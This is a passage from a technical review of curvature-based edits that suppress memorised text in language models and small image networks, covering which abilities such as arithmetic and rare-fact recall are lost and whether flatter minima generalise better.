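| Curvature edit | 6.6 tokens | 13.3 tokens |
| SVD truncation | 6.3 tokens | 12.8 tokens |

Shifting the prompts roughly doubled the amount of text the model recited under all three methods, but the amounts were still small compared with the 48 tokens the unedited model could recite. BalancedSubnet did slightly better than the other two, and the curvature edit was no better than SVD.

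The paper concludes that these methods are more robust than two older ones that Huang and colleagues tested, for which the averages rose from 19 to 35 tokens and from 23 to 36. The curvature edit's increase of 6.7 tokens is smaller than their increases of 16 and 13 in absolute terms, but larger as a proportion. Neither comparison is very informative, because the older tests used different memorised text and GPT-Neo 125M, a model about one-sixtieth the size of OLMo-2 7B.

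All of these tests used greedy decoding, but people who use language models often sample less likely options too. A passage that the edit has changed from the most likely continuation to the second most likely might therefore reappear after a few attempts. Hakimi and colleagues test for this by generating 21 continuations of each prompt with several decoding methods, and count a passage as recovered if any continuation comes close to the original. Their method, which edits a handful of vectors for each known passage, left 24.45% of 634 passages recoverable from the earlier OLMo model, compared with 32.02% for the closest rival. They did not test the curvature edit, so its 3.4% under greedy decoding is not comparable with these figures and would probably be higher under their test.

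### Larger and newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the language-model results on a model larger or newer than OLMo-2 7B, which dates from 2024, or to have independently repeated the experiment at the original sizes. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, posted on Hugging Face by the user omrifahn, describes a plan to reproduce the 1B result but reports no results. omrifahn had to guess which layers to edit because the original paper does not name them for the 1B model.

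The choice of layers relied on known memorised passages, which could seriously limit the edit's use on other models. The edit also worked on the quotes, which played no part in that choice, so settings chosen with one kind of memorised text can work on another. This doesn't show that anyone could choose good settings for a new model without some memorised text to test them on. Goodfire itself calls the method "not yet mature" and warns that it can be heavy-handed while still missing some memorised examples.

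The closest independent follow-up is by Bernstein and colleagues, who used much smaller networks.

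## Does the separation hold in other networks and for other kinds of memorisation?

In small networks, memorisation also depends mostly on flat directions, but only in some layers. For wrong labels, the result also depends on which images are used to estimate the curvature. Bernstein and colleagues tested three kinds of memorisation: images of pure noise, photographs with wrong labels, and a fixed set of regression tasks.

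Bernstein and colleagues use networks small enough that they can compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, but they leave out the curvature that links different layers. Their image classifier, ResNet-20, has about 270,000 weights in its standard design, and its largest layers have 36,864 each. The Fisher matrix for one of those layers takes up about 5 gigabytes, and a matrix for the whole network would need nearly 300 gigabytes.

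K-FAC tends to make rare directions look too flat, which might explain the separation seen in the language models. Computing the matrix exactly removes this doubt, because K-FAC's error cannot explain any separation found here.

The edit follows the same principle as the one on OLMo-2, but keeps a chosen number, K, of a layer's sharpest directions instead of a chosen share of the total curvature. Normalisation steps in ResNets rescale activations using averages recorded during training. Changing the weights makes those averages out of date, so the researchers recalculated them after every edit.

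### Images of pure noise

The clearest separation was in the first layer of the network that had memorised 500 noise images. With only about 45 of that layer's directions left, roughly a tenth of the total, the network still classified real photographs almost as well as before, but its accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

In the last layer, no choice of K removed the memorised labels of the noise images without also harming classification of the photographs. This may be because the last layer only has to sort finished representations into classes. By that stage, a network that labels every training image correctly must already represent a noise image labelled "truck" somewhat like a photograph of a truck, so the last layer would use the same weights for both.

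Merullo and colleagues also found that the choice of layer mattered, but in their vision transformer the last block was one of the two best places to edit. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* reports a third pattern, in which most memorisation occurs in the deeper layers and barely affects the early ones. This suggests that resetting the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training could restore generalisation.

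These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish where a network stores a memory from where an edit can disrupt it. The later layers receive information about an image only through the first layer. If an edit there removes the fine detail that distinguishes one noise image from another, the later layers can no longer match the images to their labels, even if the labels are still stored in those layers. A successful edit to the first layer therefore doesn't show that the memory was stored there.

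### Wrong labels, and which images to measure

Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher twice for the network trained with 10% wrong labels, using the same weights each time, once from correctly labelled images only and once from a sample of the full training set. The Fisher from correctly labelled images separated the memorised labels from general performance well, but the separation was blurred in the later layers when they used the sample of the full training set.

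Bernstein and colleagues also ranked the directions of all layers together, in what they call a block-diagonal analysis, so that a flat direction in one layer is compared with sharp directions in every other layer. The separation still appeared with the clean images but disappeared with the full training set. They trace the failure to particular layers rather than to a gradual weakening in all of them.

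Wrong labels affect the result even though the Fisher matrix doesn't use labels. The matrix is an average over images, so including the mislabelled images adds the curvature of whatever weights the network uses to recognise them. Suppose 10% of the images are mislabelled, and one direction has curvature 20 for each of them and 0 for every other image, while a generally useful direction has curvature 1 for all images. The first direction has curvature 0 on the clean images, so it is removed first, but on the full set its curvature is 20 × 0.1 = 2, which ranks it above the useful direction.

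A figure like 20 is plausible because curvature shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If a two-class network had probabilities of 0.999 on correctly labelled images and 0.95 on mislabelled ones, the p(1 − p) rule implies that each mislabelled image would contribute about 48 times as much curvature as a correctly labelled one, other things being equal. The mislabelled tenth of the images would then contribute about five times as much curvature as the other nine-tenths.

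The best separation requires knowing already which training images are clean, and anyone who knew that for the whole dataset could retrain without the bad labels. A small verified sample might be enough. Photographs from outside the training set might also work, because the network has never memorised a label for them and computing the Fisher doesn't require their labels. This would be worth testing, since networks are usually less confident on new images, which changes the average again.

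The problem doesn't seem to arise everywhere. Merullo and colleagues estimated their vision transformer's curvature from 10,000 training images and don't mention excluding mislabelled ones. A random sample would have contained about 1,000 of them, yet the edit still recovered most of the true labels. Their language-model estimate is probably closer to the clean case, because the model cannot recite most of the text in a 20-million-token sample.

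### The signal also depends on when one looks

Training time matters too, at least in the last layer. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) followed the last-layer gradients of two convolutional networks and a vision transformer while the networks learned images with 50% wrong labels. Unlike the Fisher of Bernstein and colleagues, their matrix uses the training labels and subtracts the average gradient before multiplying.

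They summarised its spectrum by the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the total. If pₖ is the k-th eigenvalue's share of the sum of all eigenvalues, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2, while two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 of their total give about 1.38. Increasing the eigenvalue in one direction raises the effective rank only if that direction's share is below 1 divided by the current effective rank. A group of images that adds mostly to weak directions will therefore raise the effective rank.

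The effective rank rose as the networks began to memorise the wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. It peaked higher when more labels were wrong, from 28.9 with clean labels to 97.1 with 60% wrong. Bathula and Joshi then recalculated the effective rank at its peak, leaving out one image at a time, to see how much each image raised it. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, about 95 of the 100 images that raised it most had wrong labels, compared with about half of all the images. The number out of 100 ranged from 69 to 96 across their networks and datasets with random wrong labels, and was about 94 for a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors.

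Like the empirical Fisher, this matrix gives little weight to images that the network has already fitted. Mislabelled images take longer to fit, so they might stand out only because their loss is still high. Bathula and Joshi tested this by examining the correctly labelled images with the highest losses. Their median contribution was 0.00006, compared with 0.071 for memorised mislabelled images. However, those correctly labelled images may still have had lower losses than the mislabelled ones.

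The contributions of individual images weakened after the network had fitted the wrong labels. This is consistent with the lack of separation in the last layer of the finished ResNet-20, though the two studies used different matrices and the ResNet-20 result concerns noise images. A researcher who examines only the finished network could miss a signal that was strong halfway through training.

### Removing the directions of a single image

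The edits so far removed directions that are flat on average. Bernstein and colleagues also computed the Fisher matrix of a single image and removed its *sharpest* directions from the weights. If memorised examples have directions that are sharp for the individual example but flat on average, both edits should damage memorisation.

With ten classes, one image's Fisher has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1 and only nine can vary independently. Removing those nine directions therefore removes every direction in which a small step would change the network's predictions for that image.

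As expected, the edit reduced accuracy more on memorised images. Photographs kept their correct class more often than noise images kept their assigned one, and the gap grew as the researchers removed more directions. In the network trained with wrong labels, correctly labelled photographs again kept their labels more often than mislabelled ones. After the edit, this network was more likely to give a mislabelled photograph its true label than the wrong one it had been trained on, although the share given their true label did not rise steadily with the number of directions removed.

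The table shows the percentage of other images classified correctly after removing 0, 1, 2, 4 or 9 directions that belong to one image.

| Directions removed belong to | Accuracy measured on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network with noise images** | | | | | | |
| A photograph | Training photographs | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| A photograph | Photographs of the same class | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
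| A photograph | Noise images | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| A noise image | Training photographs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A noise image | Noise images | 100.0 | 98.4 | 96.1 | 90.5 | 75.6 |
| A noise image | Test photographs | 84.3 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| **Network with wrong labels** | | | | | | |
| A correctly labelled photograph | Photographs of the same class | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
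| A mislabelled photograph | Mislabelled photographs (assigned labels) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| A mislabelled photograph | Test photographs | 73.4 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 72.4 |

Mislabelled photographs seem to share few directions with one another, unlike the noise images. Removing the directions of one leaves 99.8% of the other wrong labels in place, so the mislabelled photographs come much closer to each having its own directions. Ordinary photographs are in between, with a small amount of sharing within each class.

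This could make single-image edits useful for deleting one known example, but each edit lowers accuracy on new photographs by about one percentage point, whether or not the image is memorised. If these losses added up, deleting a few dozen images this way would ruin the classifier.

### Memorised tasks

The regression experiment tests memorisation of rules rather than inputs. Each sequence contains 20 pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden rule y = w·x, where x is a list of five numbers. The network is a transformer with three blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP, and represents each position with only 32 numbers. The set-up follows *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), which varied the number of rules in the training data.

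The network can predict the next y well in two ways. One is to average all the rules in the training set, giving more weight to those that better fit the earlier pairs, which requires the network to store the rules. The other is ridge regression, which works for any rule and is an ordinary least-squares fit with a small penalty on large weights.

A one-dimensional example shows how the memorising method and ridge regression differ. Suppose the training set contains only the rules w = 1 and w = 3, and the noise in y has variance 0.125. The network is then given the pair x = 1, y = 1.8, from a new rule, w = 1.8. The memorising method estimates w as about 1.08, because w = 1 fits the pair much better than w = 3. Ridge regression gives 1.8/1.125 = 1.6. After ten such pairs, ridge regression gives 1.78 and the memorising method gives 1.00. The memorising method does better on a rule from the training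 set. If the true rule is w = 1 and the noisy measurement is 1.3, it gives 1.00 and ridge regression gives 1.16.

With an intermediate number of rules, transformers first learn something like ridge regression and later switch to the memorised rules. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports this switch in a two-layer network with 16 to 128 rules. With 362 or more, the network kept the general method until the end of training. The threshold depends on the set-up, and was about 2,900 rules for the small transformers in the 2023 paper.

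Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a formula from Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution after n examples is the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ log n

where λ measures a solution's complexity. Suppose the memorising solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a λ that is higher by 10. The formula then favours the general solution until n reaches about 9,100, and the memorising one afterwards.

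λ is estimated from how much the loss rises when the weights move at random near the solution, so it is a kind of flatness measure for a whole network. With few rules to store, the memorising solution had a lower λ than the general one, so the flatter solution by this measure was not always the more general. The memorising solution's λ increased with the number of rules, and passed that of the general solution at around the point where the temporary generalisation began.

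Bernstein and colleagues edited a network that had already made the switch. Keeping only the sharpest directions of the MLP in the second block improved its predictions on new rules and worsened them on the training rules. This edit closed about half the gap to the best early-stopped model, a copy saved when performance on new rules peaked. The finished network had evidently kept part of the general method, even though its predictions no longer showed it. Editing any other component worsened performance on both kinds of rule.

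Bernstein and colleagues conclude that memorisation is concentrated in that one MLP. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give a reason to doubt that this holds generally. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. As with the regression rules, a network can either memorise the chains or estimate the probabilities from the sequence it is given.

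Gibson and colleagues traced the flow of information by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The main memorising circuit needed the attention layers and MLPs of both blocks. The early parts summarise which chain produced the sequence, and the later parts use that summary to retrieve the chain's probabilities. Damage to one component of such a circuit could disable the memory, so the regression result may identify a component the memorising circuit depends on rather than the whole circuit. The tasks differ, though, so one MLP could still matter more in regression.

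### Controls and scale

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the choice of directions matters by repeating the experiments with the singular vectors of the weight matrices and with a random basis, a control that the language-model study lacked. But the paper presents the results only as graphs and doesn't describe how they compare with the Fisher edit, so there is no number to compare with the 45-direction result. The singular-value comparison matters most because, in the larger language model, that edit performed almost the same as the curvature edit.

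The differences between layers and datasets are at least some evidence that the Fisher edit does more than damage the network generally. If memorised data were simply more fragile, edits to the last layer should also have hurt the noise images more than the photographs. In the wrong-label network, edits based on the two Fisher matrices changed the same weights but gave different results, so the choice of directions must matter there.

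OLMo-2 has 7 billion weights, about 26,000 times as many as ResNet-20. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers may change qualitatively in larger models, and that their results are not a method for editing models of any size. They also expect that other data could produce other forms of memorisation, especially where the memorised content concerns meaning or is spread over many examples. Much of what a language model memorises probably has both properties, whereas a noise image has neither.

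## Which abilities depend on the low-curvature directions?

In OLMo-2 7B, arithmetic and factual recall depend on the low-curvature directions much more than logic puzzles and reading comprehension do. Merullo and colleagues found this by running standard benchmarks on the model after the curvature edit, which had cut its recitation of memorised text to 3–16% of the unedited model's score. Logical reasoning kept 95–106% of its original score, questions that came with a source text kept 93–99%, recall of facts without a source kept 74–86%, and mathematics kept 66–74%.

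The table gives some of the scores behind these ranges, as the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last column is for BalancedSubnet.

| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | Share kept | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% | 75.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, average of 27 tasks | 49.9 | 47.5 | 95% | 46.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 86.3 | 85.4 | 99% | 85.3 |
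| TriviaQA, with the source | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, without the source | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% | 76.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% | 77.9 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% | 61.0 |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 63% | 45.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% | 27.2 |

TriviaQA gives the most direct comparison between reading an answer and recalling it. Its questions normally test recall, but Merullo and colleagues also ran a version that supplied the relevant Wikipedia page. The unedited model scored about equally well on both versions. The edit lowered its score by 13.2 points without the page and by only 4.0 points with it.

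The published ranges cover a selection of tasks, and some results fall outside them. Accuracy on multistep arithmetic, where the task is to evaluate a nested expression, fell to 40% of its original level, well below the range given for mathematics.

### The right steps and the wrong sum

One GSM8K problem shows how the edited model can fail. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. How many do they have together? Before the edit, the model worked out 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. After the edit, it wrote the same steps and got both multiplications right, but gave the total as 220.

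Most of the edited model's answers differ more from the original model's than this one does. Still, Goodfire attributes the lower scores on mathematics benchmarks largely to arithmetic mistakes. A modest rise in such mistakes would be enough to explain the drop. If a typical problem needs four calculations, and the edited model gets each one right 90% as often as before, it keeps 0.9⁴ of its score, or about 66%.

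Results on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, also suggest that the damage is specific to certain abilities. The model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

### Rare facts lose more than common ones

Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. The average score fell from 74.9% to 64.4%, but scores for the most common relations, including largest cities and the lead singers of bands, changed by only a few points in either direction. The score for chief executives, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78% of its original value.

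The averaging argument predicts this, since fewer examples contribute to the curvature of a rare fact's directions. The ranking by frequency is only approximate, though, because Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by how readily a model learns to represent them in a simple linear form, which correlates with frequency. They also took the order from OLMo-1, an earlier model with different training data.

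Rare facts might also be easier to lose because the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers, so any disturbance changes its output. But removing components from a weight matrix can also help with some rare facts, which complicates this explanation. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) truncated the singular values of selected weight matrices. The models could then answer some questions they had previously got wrong, mostly about facts that appeared infrequently in the training data. However, the researchers chose truncations that improved accuracy, so their result doesn't show what the SVD edit of OLMo-2 did to rare facts.

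### Predicting the damage from activations

Merullo and colleagues also asked whether a task's activations predict how much the edit will hurt performance on that task. In the three edited layers, they repeated the activation measurement they had used for memorised text.

Memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, did. The edit barely reduced the model's score on that quiz. Unlike the quiz, two-digit additions and subtractions activated the flat directions more, relative to the sharp ones, than ordinary text did, and the edit badly reduced the model's score on them. TriviaQA questions asked without their source text resembled arithmetic, while Boolean expressions resembled the science quiz.

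The order of the activation ratios matched the order of the losses, but the published comparison covers only these four tasks and gives no correlation across the full set of benchmarks. A prompt made of digits also differs from ordinary prose in many ways, so it could activate unusual directions whether or not the model uses them to add. The match would be more convincing if someone measured the ratios for 20 or 30 new tasks and used them to predict the losses before editing the model.

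### How much of what survives is reasoning?

The model could hardly do some of the surviving tasks even before the edit. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, three people swap objects several times and the model has to say who ends up with what. Guessing among the three options gives 33.3%, and the model scored 34.8% before the edit, so there was almost no ability for the edit to damage. The rise to 37.2% afterwards, or 107% retention, therefore doesn't show that an ability survived. The versions with five and seven objects were also close to chance before the edit.

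A fairer measure is the share of the score *above chance* that remains:

(edited score − chance) / (unedited score − chance)

| Task | Chance | Unedited | Edited | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 50 | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% | 118% |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth) | 50 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 100% | 101% |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 20 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 100% | 100% |
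| Logical deduction, seven objects | 14.3 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 93% | 87% |
| Formal fallacies | 50 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 96% | 50% |
| Navigate | 50 | 70.8 | 62.4 | 88% | 60% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | about 10 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 68% | about 44% |

The correction is rough, because a model that writes out its answer can score below chance by giving no valid option, but it still helps show which results are informative. Before the edit, the model could clearly solve Boolean expressions, web of lies and five-object deduction, and its scores on them did not fall afterwards. The result on formal fallacies is weak evidence, because the unedited model scored only 4 points above chance. Mathematics looks worse after the correction than before it.

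In the navigate task, the model reads a list of steps and turns and has to determine whether they lead back to the starting point. Like object counting, this requires keeping a running total. Performance fell on both tasks, although both look like reasoning. The dividing line in these results therefore seems to be whether a task needs exact quantities.

The results also don't show that the edit improved logic. BIG-Bench Hard has about 250 Boolean expressions, so the gain of 4.8 points is 12 questions, which could be chance. Merullo and colleagues give one of the newly correct answers as an example of improved reasoning, but its reasoning is wrong. The expression is "False or not (True) and False". The edited model grouped the first two terms, although "and" should come before "or". It then evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, when it is false. The final answer was right only because anything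 joined to "False" by "and" is false.

### Four explanations for the loss of arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend more on flat directions. The simplest explanation is that the model has memorised the answers to sums. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a model of this size to learn each answer separately. Goodfire compares this to people relying on memorised multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. If this explanation is right, the edited model should still correctly answer sums that are common in its training text but get rare ones wrong. OLMo-2's training data are public, so researchers could test this by counting how often each sum occurs.

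Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do arithmetic using something between memorisation and a general method. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and traced the answers to about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even. Many of these neurons together produce the answer, each slightly raising the probability of the right number.

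On this account, each rule helps with only a small share of the text, so it could easily lie in a flat direction. Removing some of the rules should make the model fail on particular kinds of problem, such as subtractions with results in a certain range. It should also affect the four operations differently, since about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for the others. Nikankin and colleagues tested part of this by switching off the neurons for one rule at a time. On the problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems.

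Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use a more general method. In the three models they studied, a number's representation combines a straight line for its size with positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. To add 18 and 4 on the circle of 10, the model in effect adds positions 8 and 4 to get 12, which is one full turn plus 2, the last digit of 22. The method works for any pair of numbers in the range studied, yet it needs few neurons. GPT-J, an older open model, still solved 80% of the problems when they kept 1% of its neurons and held the others at their average values.

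A method like this would be general rather than memorised, but its average curvature could still be low because most text contains no sums. Merullo and colleagues mention this possibility. If so, the edit would have removed a precise and general mechanism along with the memorised text.

### Newer evidence for a shared adder

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which Merullo also co-wrote, provides the best evidence for this third explanation. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off every *other* neuron in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

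These neurons also fit parts of the second explanation. They form groups that each compute the sum on a circle of one size, and individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an even number plus an odd one. Simple rules can therefore combine into a general method, and the two explanations may differ less than their authors suggest.

After the edit, OLMo-2's score on date understanding fell only from 62.8% to 59.6%. This is some evidence that the model doesn't use one adder for everything, since if it did, the edit should have damaged date questions too. However, many of these questions need only a small step, such as working out tomorrow's date.

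OLMo-2 may add differently from Llama. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When each number was a single token, the models could solve the task in several ways, and the number representations they learned depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights).

The edited layers may come after the ones that compute the sum. Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2's 32. Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, computes the sum in layer 18. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the sum and those from layer 19 onwards turn it into an output. If OLMo-2 is similar, the edited model may still compute the right sum but fail to output it.

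Feucht and colleagues copied part of Llama's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt to see which number the model would give. In 63% of the cases where Llama had got the month wrong, the copied state still produced the correct sum. Running the same test on the edited OLMo-2 would show whether the edit damages the calculation or the output.

The wrong answers could also help. In the sheep problem, the wrong answer, 220, differs from the correct one, 260, only in the tens digit. The two numbers have the same position on Llama's circles of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and differ only on the circles of 50 and 100. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of errors in multiplication, cites work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also cites work in which errors in long additions were mostly off by one, because noise had disturbed a carry. Choosing between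 these accounts would take more than one wrong sum, but a few thousand might be enough.

### Would any damage hurt arithmetic?

The fourth explanation is that arithmetic is fragile. A sum has one right answer, and a small disturbance to the model can make it give a wrong one, while its answer to a multiple-choice question may stay the same. Several studies have found that other kinds of damage to models also impair mathematics the most.

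Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models similar in size to OLMo-2 7B. Removing some layers made scores on GSM8K and code writing collapse, while summaries of news articles stayed about as good. To isolate the calculation, they gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 simple problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Performance still fell sharply when they removed layers near the middle of the model. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in the same model, the layers whose removal hurt performance were spread over more of the network for a mathematics benchmark than for a commonsense one.

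Rounding the weights to fewer digits to save memory has a similar effect. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports that a family of Qwen models lost an average of 13.2% of their original score on GSM8K, compared with 5.1% on CommonsenseQA and 4.0% on HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests. Part of this gap comes from guessing, but if we count only the score above chance, the loss on each multiple-choice test is about 7%, still only about half the loss on GSM8K.

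Ordinary pruning also harms the recall of facts more than the ability to read them from the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) deleted individual weights from models with up to 33 billion weights. They could remove about 30% before accuracy on TriviaQA fell by a twentieth, but about 50% when the prompt supplied the evidence. Their pruning method uses some of the same information as the curvature edit, because it tries to preserve each layer's outputs on sample text, and the resulting error depends on the activation matrix A from K-FAC. But they found the same pattern when they compared large models with smaller ones that were trained separately and not pruned.

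Fragility can't be the whole explanation, because BalancedSubnet harmed arithmetic much less than the curvature edit did. It raised perplexity slightly more, yet left GSM8K at 61.0% and multistep arithmetic at 27.2%. It damaged other abilities instead. The model's score on judging adjective order fell from 77.2% to 58.8%, compared with 72.8% after the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet also learns to keep weights that are important for ordinary text, so it is not a neutral form of damage. The comparison shows that the choice of what to remove affects which abilities suffer, but it doesn't show that curvature explains the difference in arithmetic.

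SVD truncation nearly matched the curvature edit on perplexity and recitation, but Merullo and colleagues don't report its scores on any of these benchmarks. If it also left GSM8K at around 45% and logic unharmed, the pattern would have little to do with the curvature spectrum, whereas a GSM8K score near 60% would make the case for curvature much stronger.

Writing code would be another useful test, since Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layers damaged it as badly as mathematics. They traced part of the damage to unmatched brackets. The OLMo-2 results include no code-writing benchmark, and the model scored 0% on a bracket-matching task both before and after the edit.

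Logic and reading may also have survived because the edit left the attention layers unchanged, and the model needs these layers to use information from earlier in the prompt. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) describes cases in which truncating MLP matrices in deep layers improves answers that depend on the prompt. In these cases, the full model often gives a generic word, and the truncated model gives the right answer. Applying the curvature edit to attention matrices would show whether logic survives that edit too.

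### Frequency of use or reasoning?

Frequency of use explains these results better than a scale from memory to reasoning does. Addition belongs near logic on such a scale, because it follows a rule and works on numbers the model has never seen together, but it lost more than factual recall did. The uneven loss among factual relations is also hard to explain by reasoning, since recalling a chief executive takes no more reasoning than recalling a largest city. Goodfire describes the flat directions as memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns", which is consistent with an explanation based on frequency.

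But the evidence for frequency is still limited. Only the factual-relations test varies frequency, and it uses a substitute measure from another model. Boolean expressions are presumably also rare in ordinary text, yet the edit didn't harm the model's performance on them. The model may solve them with common operations, such as following a rule stated in the prompt, but unless someone identifies those operations, this explanation could be made to fit any result. Merullo and colleagues also don't say how much arithmetic was in the 20 million tokens they used to estimate the curvature.

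Researchers could test whether the directions for arithmetic are flat only because the sample contains few sums by re-estimating the same model's curvature from text with many more of them. If rarity explains the flatness, these directions should rank higher in curvature, and an edit based on the new estimate should spare them. If arithmetic still failed after that edit, the rarity of sums in the original sample would not be the reason.

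## Do flatter minima generalise better?

Among trained networks with the same architecture and training data, those at flatter minima often generalise better, but there are many exceptions. Some of the flattest possible networks only memorise, and some sharp ones generalise very well.

### Why flatness might help

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued from description length, the number of bits needed to write down the weights. Suppose a weight lies somewhere between −1 and 1. If it can change by 0.25 in either direction while the error stays roughly constant, 2 bits are enough to specify it. If it can change by only 0.001, specifying it takes about 10 bits. A network that needs fewer bits is simpler in this sense, and simpler explanations of data tend to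 predict new data better.

One study tested a training method that searches for flat minima on 200 points from two classes, with about 5% of the labels flipped. Even the best possible classifier gets 9.27% of new points wrong on this task. Ordinary training kept adjusting the networks' weights to fit the outliers, and their error rate averaged 1.22 percentage points above this limit. The flat-minimum networks averaged 0.08 points above it.

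*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived the idea that flatter minima generalise better, with an experiment on batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update. Six networks were trained with batches of 256 and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. The large batches gave similar training accuracy but lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 points. They also led to sharper minima, where sharpness is how much the loss rises within a tiny box around the solution. The rise was roughly 9 to 220 times as large for the large-batch networks. But the difference in sharpness was a poor predictor of the drop in test accuracy. It was 167-fold on the task with the smallest drop, 0.2 points, and only 9-fold on a task with a drop of 3 points.

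According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later work traced the accuracy gap to too few weight updates and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. Sharpness may still play a role, since extra updates may also lead to flatter minima.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) makes flatness an explicit goal of training. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed choosing the weights w that minimise

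max L(w + ε) + k‖w‖², where the maximum is over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ δ

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to minimise the highest training loss within a distance δ of the weights w, plus a penalty on large weights. Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM moves a distance δ from w in the direction of the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update w. On CIFAR-100, SAM cut the error of a wide ResNet from 18.8% to 16.5% and that of another image classifier, PyramidNet, from 19.7% to 14.6%. Each SAM update needs two gradients, so Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training twice as many epochs, and SAM still did better.

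### The same function can be sharp or flat

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed how to make a network arbitrarily sharp without changing its outputs. Many networks pass each neuron's input through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights into a ReLU doubles its output, and halving the weights out of it cancels the change.

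Minima that compute the same function can differ greatly in curvature. In a model with two weights and the loss L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits perfectly and computes the same function. The Hessian at these minima has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The top eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). SAM would also treat these two solutions differently, because the highest loss within a distance of 0.05 is 0.0026 around the first and 0.125 around the second.

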